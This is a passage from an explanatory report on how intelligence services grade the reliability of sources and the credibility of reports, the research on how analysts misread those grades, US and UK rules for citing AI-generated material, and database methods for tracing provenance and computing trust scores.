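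The independence rule must therefore allow the source's record to bear on whether his claim is true, but it can still prevent that record from being counted twice. Suppose the officer raises his estimate of the claim's probability from 10% to 31% because of the dock worker's good record, and then chooses the number. If the analyst sees the B and raises the estimate again, the odds go from 4/9 to 16/9, a probability of 64%. To avoid this, the officer should base the number on how probable the claim is apart from this source's record, and the analyst should then apply the letter once.

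Icard's formal logic starts with credibility, assigning a degree to each rating from 1 to 6. Each letter from A to F then corresponds to an operation that adjusts that degree to give a final credibility score. The logic uses a plausibility model, which ranks possible situations from more to less plausible, so an officer doesn't need a figure such as 80% for the source. However, the size of each letter's effect comes from how the operation is defined, not from the source's measured record.

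Icard argues that the procedure itself needs revision, partly because in experiments, officers treated the two ratings as related and gave credibility more weight. He would rate information on a single credibility scale, with reliability in a secondary role. A service could still store the original letter and number beside the final score to preserve the difference between A5 and E1.

A final score also requires deciding what makes one report better than another. Icard reduces each scale to three levels and matches the nine combinations to nine types of message, which he ranks by quality. A false claim from an honest source ranks above a true claim from a dishonest one, because the dishonest source intends to deceive. This order makes sense to someone managing agents, but an analyst who only needs to know whether missiles are coming would prefer the true claim.

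The ranking depends on treating reliability largely as honesty, but the code's descriptions also include competence. An honest dock worker with poor eyesight may be wrong as often as a liar. The reliability of equipment doesn't depend on intention. A record of how often the source was right covers all these cases.

### When other sources confirm a claim

The highest credibility rating creates another difficulty, because the sources that confirm a report vary in quality too. Suppose a second dock worker, also right 80% of the time, reports the missiles after seeing them himself. If the two men's errors are independent, his report multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the probability rises from 31% to 64%. If he only repeats what the first man told him, the probability should stay at 31%. Raising it would count the first man's report twice, just as his reliability is counted twice when the officer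 and the analyst both apply his letter. If the second man's reports are no better than guesses, his agreement adds nothing, even if it is independent.

An officer who gives a claim a 1 must therefore judge how reliable and how independent the other sources are. The independence rule allows this because it excludes only the letter of the source that made the claim. But *JDP 2-00* bases the letters largely on how accurate a source has been and how well it has agreed with others over time. The other sources' letters help determine this claim's number, and claims with good numbers help determine future letters. Sources that copy one another could earn good letters simply by agreeing, unless the service checks some of their reports against events.

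*JDP 2-00* warns about circular reporting, in which the same information returns through another channel and looks like confirmation. It also notes that enemies now plan deceptions that reach several sources at once. NATO tells units that collect one kind of intelligence not to mix in other units' material before analysts combine all the sources. Keeping the material separate also lets analysts trace a report back to the people who collected it.

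Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, studied the same problem in warnings about cyberattacks. They recommend that every warning indicate whether it is the first report of an incident or is based on an earlier one. They also show that independent reports can be hard to combine, because a confidence level doesn't show what an organisation believed before it looked at the evidence. For example, two organisations might each report a threat with medium confidence. If both first thought the threat was serious and then found that it didn't look too bad, the two reports together should lower the reader's concern. The same reports should raise it if both organisations had expected nothing and then found signs of a problem.

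A 1 means "confirmed by other sources" in the British doctrine but "completely credible" in NATO's manual. An officer using NATO's definition could give a 1 to a very clear photograph that nobody has corroborated. The same two-character grade may therefore represent different evidence, and *JDP 2-00* advises staff to learn how their partners grade.

### Rules for AI-generated material

The United States takes a different approach to sources in finished intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, asks analysts to describe sources in prose in its 2015 directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. A description may cover a source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, and the age of the information. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of all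 the sources together, including which ones corroborate or contradict each other. The directive does not mention AI.

Section 909 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* would have required the director to tell Congress whether this and other directives gave analysts enough guidance on using and sourcing AI tools. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the provision as defunct.

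ODNI addressed how to cite AI in a December 2024 standard for open-source and commercial information, ICS 206-01. It covers both classification models and generative AI, according to Federal News Network, and replaces a 2017 standard that was not public. Pangea Research explains that analysts must now cite AI tools in enough detail, including the model version, prompt and settings, for readers to judge what a tool contributed and how far to trust it.

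Pangea Research compares this with describing a human source. A model's training data corresponds to the source's access, and its accuracy rate to the source's reliability. The standard also covers data that has passed through a third party, for which the citation should identify who created the original data, where it is hosted, and what changes the provider made. These details would help a reader grade an AI output, but the requirement concerns citation and does not specify which grade to give.

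ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires US intelligence agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent this. Agencies must also keep outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable, and register their models in a central inventory. Staff remain accountable for conclusions they draw with AI, and must be able to challenge or reject its findings. The directive's policy rules don't include a grading scale for AI outputs.

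*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security in the UK, examines how to communicate trust and uncertainty in "AI-enriched intelligence" to senior officials. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the work (Tsolova, 2024, *Centre for Emerging Technology & Security publish report on AI*). The researchers spent seven months gathering evidence across UK intelligence agencies, assessment bodies and other government departments. The study is research rather than doctrine, and it concerns what to tell decision-makers, a later step than an officer's first grading of a report.

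Neither these British and American documents nor NATO's manual gives a rule for choosing the letter and number of an AI-generated report. NATO's current doctrine, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security* (2020), may contain one, but it is restricted. For now, the closest fit is probably the British guidance on technical sources, which bases the letter on a system's capabilities and limitations. An officer who knows nothing about a model's capabilities or record would have to give it an F, even if the model's stated confidence is 99%.

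## What went wrong when analysts used these grades?

In the late 1960s the US Army was developing a computer system for its field headquarters. The system rejected any intelligence report that was missing either the letter or the number grade. Officers often left the grades out, so the Army's behavioural scientists began to study how officers used the two scales. They found that the grades officers did supply had problems too.

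### Three quarters of the grades were B2

*Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968) examined the messages that two Army divisions filed over seven days of a field exercise. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) gives the study's main figures. Officers rated fewer than half of the reports. Of the ratings they gave, 87% paired a letter with the number of the same rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and B2 alone accounted for 74%. A reader who knew the letter could therefore have guessed the number in about seven out of eight rated reports.

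Officers may have chosen one rating and copied its rank to the other scale, but the exercise itself could also have produced matching grades. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969), in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*, point out that exercise scripts rarely include ambiguous or deliberately deceptive messages. Without a false report from a trusted source or a true one from an unreliable source, officers have little reason to write A5 or E1. These short field reports also came almost entirely from the Army's own troops and patrols, so most of them may have deserved a B.

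In *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, Irwin and Mandel (2019) suggest that officers might also choose B2 to present a report as valuable without looking overconfident or uncritical themselves. Whatever the reason, readers can't use a grade shared by three quarters of the rated reports to decide which of those reports to doubt.

In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the school's approved answers. The officers' letters differed from the approved ones about 15% of the time and their numbers 49% of the time. The approved answers were themselves judgements, not a record of which reports proved true, so these figures are not error rates in the usual sense.

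The gap between the two scales probably arises because the letter rates only how reliable the source has been, while the number combines whether other sources confirm the claim with whether it fits what the service already knows. Samet gives the example of a few sources that all report the same highly improbable thing. Their agreement warrants a 1, but the improbability of the claim warrants a 5.

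The Army tried to help officers with flow charts of yes-or-no questions that led to a grade. One version followed the field manual, and another used suggestions from teachers at an intelligence school in Germany. Neither made officers faster or more accurate. Ringel and colleagues concluded that an intelligence officer has no time for such a scheme, even with every step laid out.

### What the grades meant to 37 captains

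A grade also has to mean the same thing to the officer who writes it and the analyst who reads it. Samet tested this with Army captains who were close to finishing an intelligence course. They completed written tasks and repeated most of them two weeks later. Of the 49 captains who attended both sessions, he excluded 12 because some of their answers were incoherent. Of the remaining 37, 21 had used the scales at work. Excluding almost a quarter of the captains probably makes the results look more consistent than they would for officers in general.

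The captains scored 64% on average when they had to fill in missing words in the scales' definitions, and even those with experience scored only 71%. Samet then let them read the manual's section on ratings and keep it beside them for the remaining tasks.

In the first of these, the captains imagined that the enemy was certain to attack one of two camps. One report named camp X and another named camp Y, and each captain had to pick the more likely target from the grades alone, for example A3 against C1. In every pair, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number, and the 100 pairs covered every such combination of grades from A1 to E5. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain favoured the better letter in most pairs in both sessions.

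Samet also asked for the probability that a report with each grade was true. The table gives the captains' average answers in percent.

| Credibility | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 92 | 87 | 81 | 75 |
| 2 | 86 | 81 | 74 | 64 | 56 |
| 3 | 74 | 67 | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| 4 | 55 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| 5 | 38 | 31 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

Moving from 1 to 5 lowers the estimate by 61 points on average, while moving from A to E lowers it by 28, so the number affected the captains' estimates about twice as much as the letter. This preference is reasonable, since the number is a judgement about the claim itself and the letter bears on the claim only indirectly. But it also means the captains relied more on the rating that officers in the Baker and Mace study had found harder to assign.

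The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades; the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89. They agreed much less on what percentage each grade stood for. When Samet showed them a rating by itself, their estimates for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%.

That range matters a lot when an analyst combines a report with other evidence. Suppose the captains' estimates represent how often a C source is right. By the odds formula for a source's record, a source that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of its claim by 4. A source that is right 40% of the time multiplies them by two thirds, making the claim less likely. So if an officer grades a source C to recommend its report, an analyst could treat the report as evidence against its own claim.

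Individual captains were not fully consistent either. A captain might choose the A3 report over the C1 report and later give C1 the higher probability. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), which reviews Samet's work, reports that about a third of the comparisons between the two tasks produced such a contradiction or a tie.

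### Did the captains break the independence rule?

Another of Samet's tasks concerned the rule that officers must judge the source and the information separately. The captains imagined that a computer fault had wiped out one of a report's two ratings. They then estimated the chance of each possible missing rating, such as a 4 when the letter was a B. Ten of the 37 gave every possible rating the same chance, whatever the surviving rating was. The other 27 expected the ratings to match. For a C source, they thought a 3 was most likely and other numbers were less likely the further they were from 3.

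Samet counts only the ten as having treated the scales as independent, and he concludes that the assumption of independence fails on logical and empirical grounds. But this task can't show that the other 27 would break the rule when grading a report. An officer can judge each report's source and content separately, and the two ratings will still tend to match over many reports, because good sources make more true claims. The closing questionnaire is better evidence, because 24 of the 37 captains answered that they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

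In the task, the 27 captains also treated unknown sources (F) much like bad ones (E), although an F is not a bad mark. They expected a report from an F source to carry a 6 most often, 27% of the time, but their estimates for 1 to 5 were nearly the same as for an E source. They expected a 5 ("improbable") 21% of the time and a 1 ("confirmed by other sources") only 9% of the time.

### Exact figures did not cure the problem

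Replacing the labels with percentages would settle what a C means, but readers would still have to combine the percentage with the content of the report. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, tested how well people do this. He gave 22 soldiers, recently trained to interpret images, problems that each had two competing hypotheses. The soldiers knew exactly how reliable each source was and how strongly its data, if true, favoured one hypothesis. They stated the odds for the hypothesis they preferred.

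Johnson compared the soldiers' answers with those given by Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. The soldiers were generally too cautious, but their odds rose relative to the correct ones as reliability fell, and they were generally too confident when the sources were least reliable.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an observer would find tanks at a crossroads in 90% of cases when an attack is coming and in 10% of cases when it isn't. A sighting that was certainly correct would favour an attack by 9 to 1. Now suppose that the observer is right only 60% of the time, both when there are tanks and when there are none. The chance that he reports tanks is

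0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 if an attack is coming;

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42 if it isn't.

His report therefore favours an attack by only about 1.4 to 1. The soldiers' answers and explanations suggested that they instead judged the data as if it were true and then scaled the result down for reliability. This shortcut takes 60% of 9 and gives odds of 5.4 to 1, almost four times too high. For an observer who is right 90% of the time, it exaggerates less, giving 8.1 to 1 instead of 4.6 to 1. The shortcut exaggerates most when an unreliable source reports something that would be strong evidence if true.

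### One probability or two ratings?

Samet proposed replacing the two ratings on each report with a single probability that the report is true. The officer would base it on everything available, including the source's reliability, other reports for and against the claim, the situation, and the time and place. The service would still record how often each source had been right, perhaps with separate figures for different subjects. It would use these records to manage its sources, and an analyst who knew nothing else about a claim could use the source's record as the best estimate of that probability.

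Ringel and colleagues suspected that many officers first form a rough likelihood and then convert it to one of the six numbers, losing detail. In one of their studies, students at an intelligence school sorted reports by importance and agreed significantly with one another, which suggested that officers can judge a report's worth without the scales.

Under the proposal, a report marked 70% would leave less room for interpretation than one marked C2, and a computer model could use the figure directly. The analyst would also know that the officer had already allowed for the source's record, so they would be less likely to both count it. Of Samet's captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it. If they could know only one of the present ratings, all but two would have chosen the number rather than the letter.

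But a single figure doesn't distinguish an A5 from an E1, and it is harder to correct if a source turns out to have lied. It also doesn't show whether independent sources have confirmed the claim, which a grade of 1 is meant to show.

Samet's experiment measured how captains interpreted grades, not whether their own probability estimates matched outcomes, so it doesn't show that officers could supply sound probabilities. Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting officers to give calibrated ones. An officer's probability is a kind of self-reported confidence, so it needs the same checks against outcomes as a language model's confidence.

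A rating is also useful only as long as it stays with the report. *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) found in online experiments that when people pass on claims by word of mouth, they tend to leave out information about how reliable those claims are. Someone summarising a report can easily omit a letter grade recorded in a separate field, though a percentage can get lost as well.

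A service with a database would probably do best to store both ratings and calculate the single probability from them whenever someone needs to sort reports. Icard's logic does something similar. Samet wanted the service to keep the source's record too, so his proposal differs from the two-rating system mainly in what the analyst sees on each report. That choice mattered more in 1975, when forms were on paper and computers were scarce.

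### Are conflicting grades harder to read?

Grades such as A5 and E1 are the main reason to keep two ratings, so the case for two ratings would be weaker if analysts read these grades inconsistently. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 57 participants in all (*Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, 2023). Participants judged how likely information with a given grade was to be accurate, and later judged the same grades again. Their two answers differed more for conflicting grades such as A5 and E1 than for matching ones such as A1 and E5.

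Kelly and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, suspected that the scoring rule had produced this result, because it tends to make pairs of answers near 0 or 100 look more consistent than pairs near 50. Participants give their most extreme answers to matching grades, since nearly everyone thinks A1 information is true and E5 information is false. Those answers would therefore look consistent even if participants read matching grades no more carefully than the rest.

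The new study tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each person saw six grades with no report attached. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice except the one about trustworthiness.

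The earlier pattern disappeared with a new scoring rule. The analysts were most consistent on partly matching grades such as A3 and least consistent on fully matching ones. When the researchers then applied the new rule to the 2023 data, the average error (0 means both answers were identical) was 0.30 for matching grades, 0.23 for conflicting ones and 0.20 for those in between.

The new rule mildly penalises extreme answers, which biases the comparison against matching grades, so these figures don't prove that matching grades are harder to read. A fairer test compares grades that all tend to draw answers near the middle. In the 2023 data, the error was 0.16 for C3, a matching grade, and 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, which are conflicting grades. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Conflicting grades may be somewhat harder to read consistently, but Kelly and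 colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, and it is too weak to justify dropping the second rating.

The study also found that the weight people give to a source depends on whether they are asked about accuracy or trust. Analysts rated E1 information as more accurate than A5 information, but they rated A5 as more trustworthy. In all three pairs where one item had the better letter and the other had the better number, analysts put more trust in the information from the better source. Members of the public did so in two of the three. A company that asks its reviewers whether they trust an answer may therefore learn what they think of the documents behind it instead of whether the answer is right.

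For accuracy, the analysts preferred the better number only when comparing E1 with A5, and the public showed no clear preference. Samet's captains had favoured the number much more strongly. Kelly and colleagues suggest the difference may come from his scenario, which described a plausible attack and asked whether it would happen, whereas their own participants saw only grades.

The grades shown to Samet's captains and to Kelly and colleagues' participants did not belong to real reports, so no answer could be right or wrong about a particular report. The answers in both studies show how people interpret the scales, but not whether reports from A sources are true more often than reports from C sources, which is what an analyst most needs to know.

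### A low grade on a true warning

In 1950, US intelligence dismissed South Korean warnings of an attack from the North, and North Korea invaded that June. Irwin and Mandel cite this as a case where a low opinion of the source led analysts to disregard true reports.

The invasion doesn't prove that the low rating was wrong. A source that warns of an attack ten times and is right once deserves a low rating, and its one true warning will carry the same rating as the nine false ones. But analysts should only give a low-rated report less weight, and they can easily ignore it altogether. Johnson describes this habit in manual intelligence systems, where analysts short of time often discard low-quality data that could have contributed a lot.

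Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an invasion at 5%, and five weak sources, each right 60% of the time, warn that one is coming. The first warning raises the chance only to about 7%, which may not seem worth a commander's attention. If the sources' errors are independent, all five warnings together raise it to about 29%. An analyst who throws out each warning as it arrives will still put the chance at 5% after the fifth. But if all five sources rely on the same contact, their warnings together should raise the estimate little more than one warning would.

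### Which faults would automated grading share?

More than 80% of Samet's captains blamed officers who could not assess and interpret the ratings correctly, rather than the scales. Samet thought most of the evidence pointed to the scales. The failure of the flow charts supports him to some extent, because a step-by-step guide should have helped if officers were misapplying clear rules. The scales were at fault for using labels without agreed values and a number that measures two things at once, while users were at fault for reading F as a bad mark and overrating weak sources. The large number of B2s could be the fault of either, since officers had reasons to play safe and the scales offered only five usable steps.

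A program that grades AI outputs can avoid several of these faults. It can store "33 right out of 40" where an officer had to write B, so the grade has a definite meaning. It can apply Bayes' theorem the same way every time, and a heavy workload doesn't cause it to skip ratings. A company can also check a sample of answers at each grade and count the errors, which these experiments did not do.

The bunching of grades could easily return. If the company's assistant draws most of its answers from the same few approved files, most answers will get the same grade, even if the grades are calculated honestly. More staff training wouldn't help. The company would need finer records, such as separate error rates for different subjects, as Samet suggested for human sources.

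Copying could also return if the company uses one language model to rate both the source and the claim. If the words "signed contract" appear above a passage, the model may rate the claim as more credible because of them, which would count the source twice. The company can test for this by having the model rate the same claim with and without the source's name. Giving new documents a default score of zero would repeat the captains' mistake about F.

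The risk of repeating the Korean mistake depends on where in the system the low grade takes effect. Under the routing rule, an answer with a low grade goes to a reviewer, so a true answer from a poor source takes some staff time but still gets read. If the company instead sets its search step to drop low-graded documents before they reach the model, the assistant will answer from what remains. That answer may have high confidence and a good source grade, and no reviewer will know that a dropped document contradicted it.

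## How do databases trace data and compute trust from its origins?

A figure computed from a database may depend on dozens of rows in several tables, but unlike an intelligence report, it does not come with its sources attached. Database researchers have developed exact methods for finding those rows and for combining their trust scores into a score for the result. They have also tried to estimate the scores of the rows themselves, which is much harder.

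### Which rows produced this result?

A database query builds a new table from existing ones. Cui and Widom (2000), in *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, describe an investor who keeps a list of promising industries. A query compiles it from three tables, which hold closing prices, company earnings and share purchases. The list includes an industry if at least one of its stocks closed above the average price paid for it and costs less than 40 times its earnings per share. The list contains only the words "computer" and "medicine", so the investor can't tell from it why either industry qualified.

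The lineage of "computer" is the set of four source rows that produced it: the closing price of a stock called BBB, its earnings, and two purchases of its shares. Another computer stock, CCC, appears in all three tables but is not in the lineage because it did not meet the conditions.

For a single operation, such as joining two tables, Cui and Widom define a result's lineage as the largest set of input rows that meets two conditions. Running the operation on those rows alone must give exactly that result, and each row must contribute to it. For a longer query, the tracing works backwards one operation at a time to the original tables. Software can write the tracing query automatically from the original query's definition.

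This kind of tracing needs the source tables, which may have changed or disappeared by the time someone asks where a result came from. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, call this the lazy approach. It adds no work when the query runs and needs no changes to an existing system. The eager approach records the origins while the query runs, which takes time and storage, but the record can still be used after the source data has gone. A company whose staff edit its files every day needs the eager approach or dated copies of the files to examine last month's answers.

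### Why- and where-provenance

Lineage lists every row that contributed to a result, but the result may not need all of them. Cheney and colleagues use the example of a travel website with one table of agencies and another of tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours, and one result is BayTours, 415-1200. Its lineage has three rows: the agency's own entry, a boat tour to Santa Cruz and a boat tour to Monterey. If the Santa Cruz tour were an error, the Monterey tour would still justify listing BayTours.

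*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced two finer records. Why-provenance lists the combinations of rows that are each enough to produce the result. BayTours has two, because its agency entry can be combined with either the Santa Cruz tour or the Monterey tour. A customer who doubts that BayTours runs boat trips should check those tours. Where-provenance records the place from which the query copied a value. The phone number came from one cell in the agency entry, so a customer who dials it and reaches the wrong business should check that cell.

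Both records can depend on how a programmer phrased the query. The name "BayTours" appears in both tables, and a query can copy it from either one, giving the same result but different where-provenance. A trust score based on where-provenance could therefore change after a programmer tidied up the query. DBNotes, a system that carries users' comments from source cells to query results, has an optional mode that deals with this by collecting every comment that at least one equivalent version of the query would carry over.

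### A formula for each result

In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) noticed that databases which count duplicate rows, handle missing data or store probabilities all do the same kind of calculation. They proposed giving each source row a label and writing each result's origins as a formula. The formula multiplies the labels of rows that the query used together and adds the alternative ways of reaching the result. If t1 labels the BayTours entry, t2 the Santa Cruz tour and t3 the Monterey tour, the formula for the listing of BayTours is t1·t2 + t1·t3.

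Such a formula can show a difference in trust that a plain list of rows does not. In one of their examples, two results both depend on rows r and s. The first has the formula 2r² + rs, so the query derives it in three ways, two using r twice and one using both r and s. The second has the formula 2s² + rs. If r is unreliable, the first result has no support left, because every term contains r, but the second can still be derived from s alone.

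The calculation must obey the rules of a commutative semiring, which is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that work as in ordinary arithmetic, except that subtraction and division need not exist. Order and grouping don't matter, multiplying by 0 gives 0, and a·(b + c) equals a·b + a·c. Green and colleagues proved that the standard rules for rearranging queries hold exactly when the values attached to the rows form a commutative semiring.

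They also proved that a database can run the query once with labels, store the formulas, and put in values later, and get the same result as running the query on those values from the start. So if a company lowers its trust in one document, it can rescore every result that used the document without rerunning any queries.

Suppose the Monterey tour does not exist and t3 is instead an entry in a tourist office's list of boat operators, which also gives BayTours and its number. The formula is now t1·t2 + t3. Suppose the three rows have trust scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The formula can be used to answer several questions, depending on what "multiply" and "add" mean.

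| Reading | Rows used together | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of derivations, each row counting as 1 | multiply | add | 2 |
| Do trusted rows support it, if t2 is not trusted? | and | or | yes |
| Weakest link | take the lowest score | take the highest score | 0.8 |
| Probability, if the rows are independent | multiply | 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) | 0.888 |

In the weakest-link reading, t1 and t2 together score 0.8, the lower of their two scores. This is higher than the tourist office's 0.6, so the result scores 0.8. In the probability reading, t1 and t2 are both right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The chance that this derivation fails and the tourist office is also wrong is 0.28 × 0.4 = 0.112, so the result scores 1 − 0.112 = 0.888.

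A weaker second source raises the score from 0.72 to 0.888 in the probability reading but adds nothing in the weakest-link reading. The weakest-link reading also scores long chains too high. Ten rows used together, each scored 0.9, still get 0.9, although the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. The probability reading handles both cases better, provided that the scores are probabilities and the rows' errors are independent.

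Trust can also be a simple yes or no. ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between organisations, lets each organisation list the rows and mappings it distrusts. A mapping is a rule that converts data from one organisation's format to another's. Cheney and colleagues explain that the system accepts a new row only if at least one of its derivations relies entirely on trusted rows and mappings. It therefore rejects a row derived from trusted data through a distrusted mapping, unless the row also has a fully trusted derivation. When someone deletes a source row, the same formulas show which rows have no remaining derivation and must be removed.

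### Counting the same row twice

Now suppose that t3 is the Monterey tour again, with its score still at 0.6. The formula is t1·t2 + t1·t3, and the derivations have probabilities of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A program that treats them as independent gets

1 − (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.54) = 0.871.

But both derivations use the agency entry, so if t1 is wrong they fail together. The correct calculation uses t1 once. The listing is supported if t1 is right and at least one of the tours is right:

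0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.828.

The higher figure counts one agency entry twice, like an analyst who counts a second dock worker who only repeated the first one's story. The error arises because the rule 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) breaks the semiring law a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c when x and y are plain numbers. To avoid it, Green and colleagues attach an event to each row, such as "this row is right", combine the events, and calculate the probability only at the end. The weakest-link reading gives 0.8 however the program groups the terms, because repeating a score doesn't change the minimum or maximum.

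### How Trio avoids the error

*Trio* (Widom, 2005) presented a database system that manages data, its accuracy and its lineage together. *ULDBs* (Benjelloun, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2006) describes a version of Trio that first runs the query and stores each result with its lineage. It then calculates each result's confidence from that lineage and the confidence of the original rows.

Their example is a toy crime database. Amy says she saw an Acura at the scene, with confidence 0.8, and Betty says the same with confidence 0.4. Hank drives an Acura, with confidence 0.6. If the database calculates confidence while it runs the query, the answer can depend on the order of operations. Matching each sighting with Hank's car first gives 0.48 and 0.24, and combining these as if they were independent makes Hank a suspect with confidence 0.605. Trio's stored lineage shows that both matches use the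 same record of Hank's car, so the system counts it once and calculates 0.6 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.528.

Ignoring lineage can also make a score too low. *Trio-One* (Mutsuzaki, Theobald and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a witness who saw either a Honda (probability 0.6) or a Mazda (0.4), and a man, Frank, who drives either a Honda (0.7) or a Mazda (0.3). The cars can't match as both Hondas and Mazdas, so the chance that Frank's car matches the one the witness saw is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. A program that treated the two matches as independent would get 0.49.

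Keeping the two jobs separate also lets the database run the query in whatever order is fastest and leave the confidence column blank until somebody asks about a particular result. Waiting is especially useful for some queries, because the exact calculation can become impractically slow as tables grow. For those, Benjelloun and colleagues suggest estimating the confidence by random simulation.

Trio can use lineage to avoid double counting only when the lineage records the shared origin. If the website that supplied Betty's sighting had copied Amy's without disclosing it, Trio would store two separate rows and treat them as independent. Trio also takes the confidence of the original rows as given, so someone still has to decide that Amy deserves 0.8.

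### Where the first scores come from

The best basis for that number is a track record, such as the 33 correct reports out of 40 in the dock worker's file. Most sources have no such record because nobody has checked enough of their claims, so researchers have looked for ways to infer trust from how those claims agree or conflict.

*Trust Evaluation of Data Provenance* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2008) scores both data and the parties that supply or process it. An item's score is the probability that it is correct, and a provider's score is the expected trustworthiness of its items. The two scores depend on each other, so the procedure gives every provider a starting score, calculates the items' scores, uses them to recalculate the providers' scores, and repeats until the scores stabilize.

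Four factors affect an item's score. Similar items raise the score, conflicting items lower it, and similar items raise it less if they came by the same route. If a party derived the item from other data, the score also depends on that data and that party. What counts as a conflict varies between fields, so users supply their own rule.

The third factor puts a number on independence. A path is the list of parties that an item passed through, and

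path similarity = (steps in the longer path − steps that differ) / steps in the longer path.

Suppose two reports of a man's whereabouts come from different airports but pass through the same two police stations. Two of their three steps match, so the similarity is 2/3. The method gives the first report a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 1 − 2/3, so together they count as about 1.33 reports. Three reports that took the same path count as one.

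The formula for support then has an odd consequence. For a group of N similar reports with an average weight of w, it is

support = e^(−d / (N × w)),

where d is the difference between the two least similar reports in the group. When the reports differ slightly, more of them, or more varied paths, bring the support closer to 1. But if they are identical, d is 0 and the support is exactly 1, whether the group contains one report or fifty. A lone report has nothing to differ from, so it also gets the maximum. An operator who adopted this formula would need to treat such cases separately.

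### Letting sources and claims score each other

TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu described in *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web* (2008), applies the same circular reasoning to websites that contradict one another. One of its tests used online bookshops, which often disagree about a book's authors. The method starts by giving every site the same trust score and then alternates between two formulas:

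confidence in a claim = 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)…, where t₁, t₂ and so on are the trust scores of the sites that make it;

trust in a site = the average confidence of its claims.

Suppose that shops with trust scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give one list of authors, and a shop with a score of 0.6 gives another. The formula assigns 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 to the first list and 0.6 to the second, although they can't both be right. TruthFinder therefore lets claims about the same book affect one another. It converts each confidence s to a score σ = −ln(1 − s), so that support from different sites adds up, and then calculates

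adjusted σ = σ + ρ × (sum over rival claims of their σ × implication);

final confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ × adjusted σ)).

The implication is a number from −1 to 1. It is positive if the rival claim partly supports this one, as when a shop omits one of two authors, and negative if the two claims conflict. The constant ρ sets how much rival claims affect the score, and γ shrinks all the scores because the sites may not be independent. With ρ at 0.5, γ at 0.3 and an implication of −0.5, the two lists end up with scores of 0.75 and 0.50.

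These still add up to more than 1, so they are not calibrated probabilities, but they do rank the better-supported list first.

Yin, Han and Yu used pictures of book covers to check the author lists for 100 books. TruthFinder got 85 lists right, while choosing the most common list got 71 right. The large bookseller Barnes & Noble got 64 right, so in this test a bookseller's fame was a poor guide to its accuracy.

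*From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compared twelve of these methods, including TruthFinder, and found that checking only a small part of the data biases the evaluation. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues add that no single method suits every case, and suggest combining several. A company that wanted to use one of these methods would have to test it on its own documents and check enough of the answers by hand.

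### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

As with the Admiralty Code's letter grades, bookshops that copy the same faulty catalogue can gain trust simply by agreeing with each other, and then outvote a careful shop on the next book.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava addressed this in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). Their method relies on two sources that know their subject often giving the same right answer but being unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, every question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. The table gives the chance of each outcome for one question.

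| Outcome | Independent sources | One copies the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

Each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 40, so two of them raise the odds about 1,600 times. A shared right answer multiplies the odds by only 1.2, but even that small factor can mislead if the assumed error rate is wrong. Two independent sources that agree on 50 right answers would seem to be copying, because 50 factors of 1.2 raise the odds about 9,100 times. If the method used the sources' true error rate of 1% each, the same 50 answers would raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.5.

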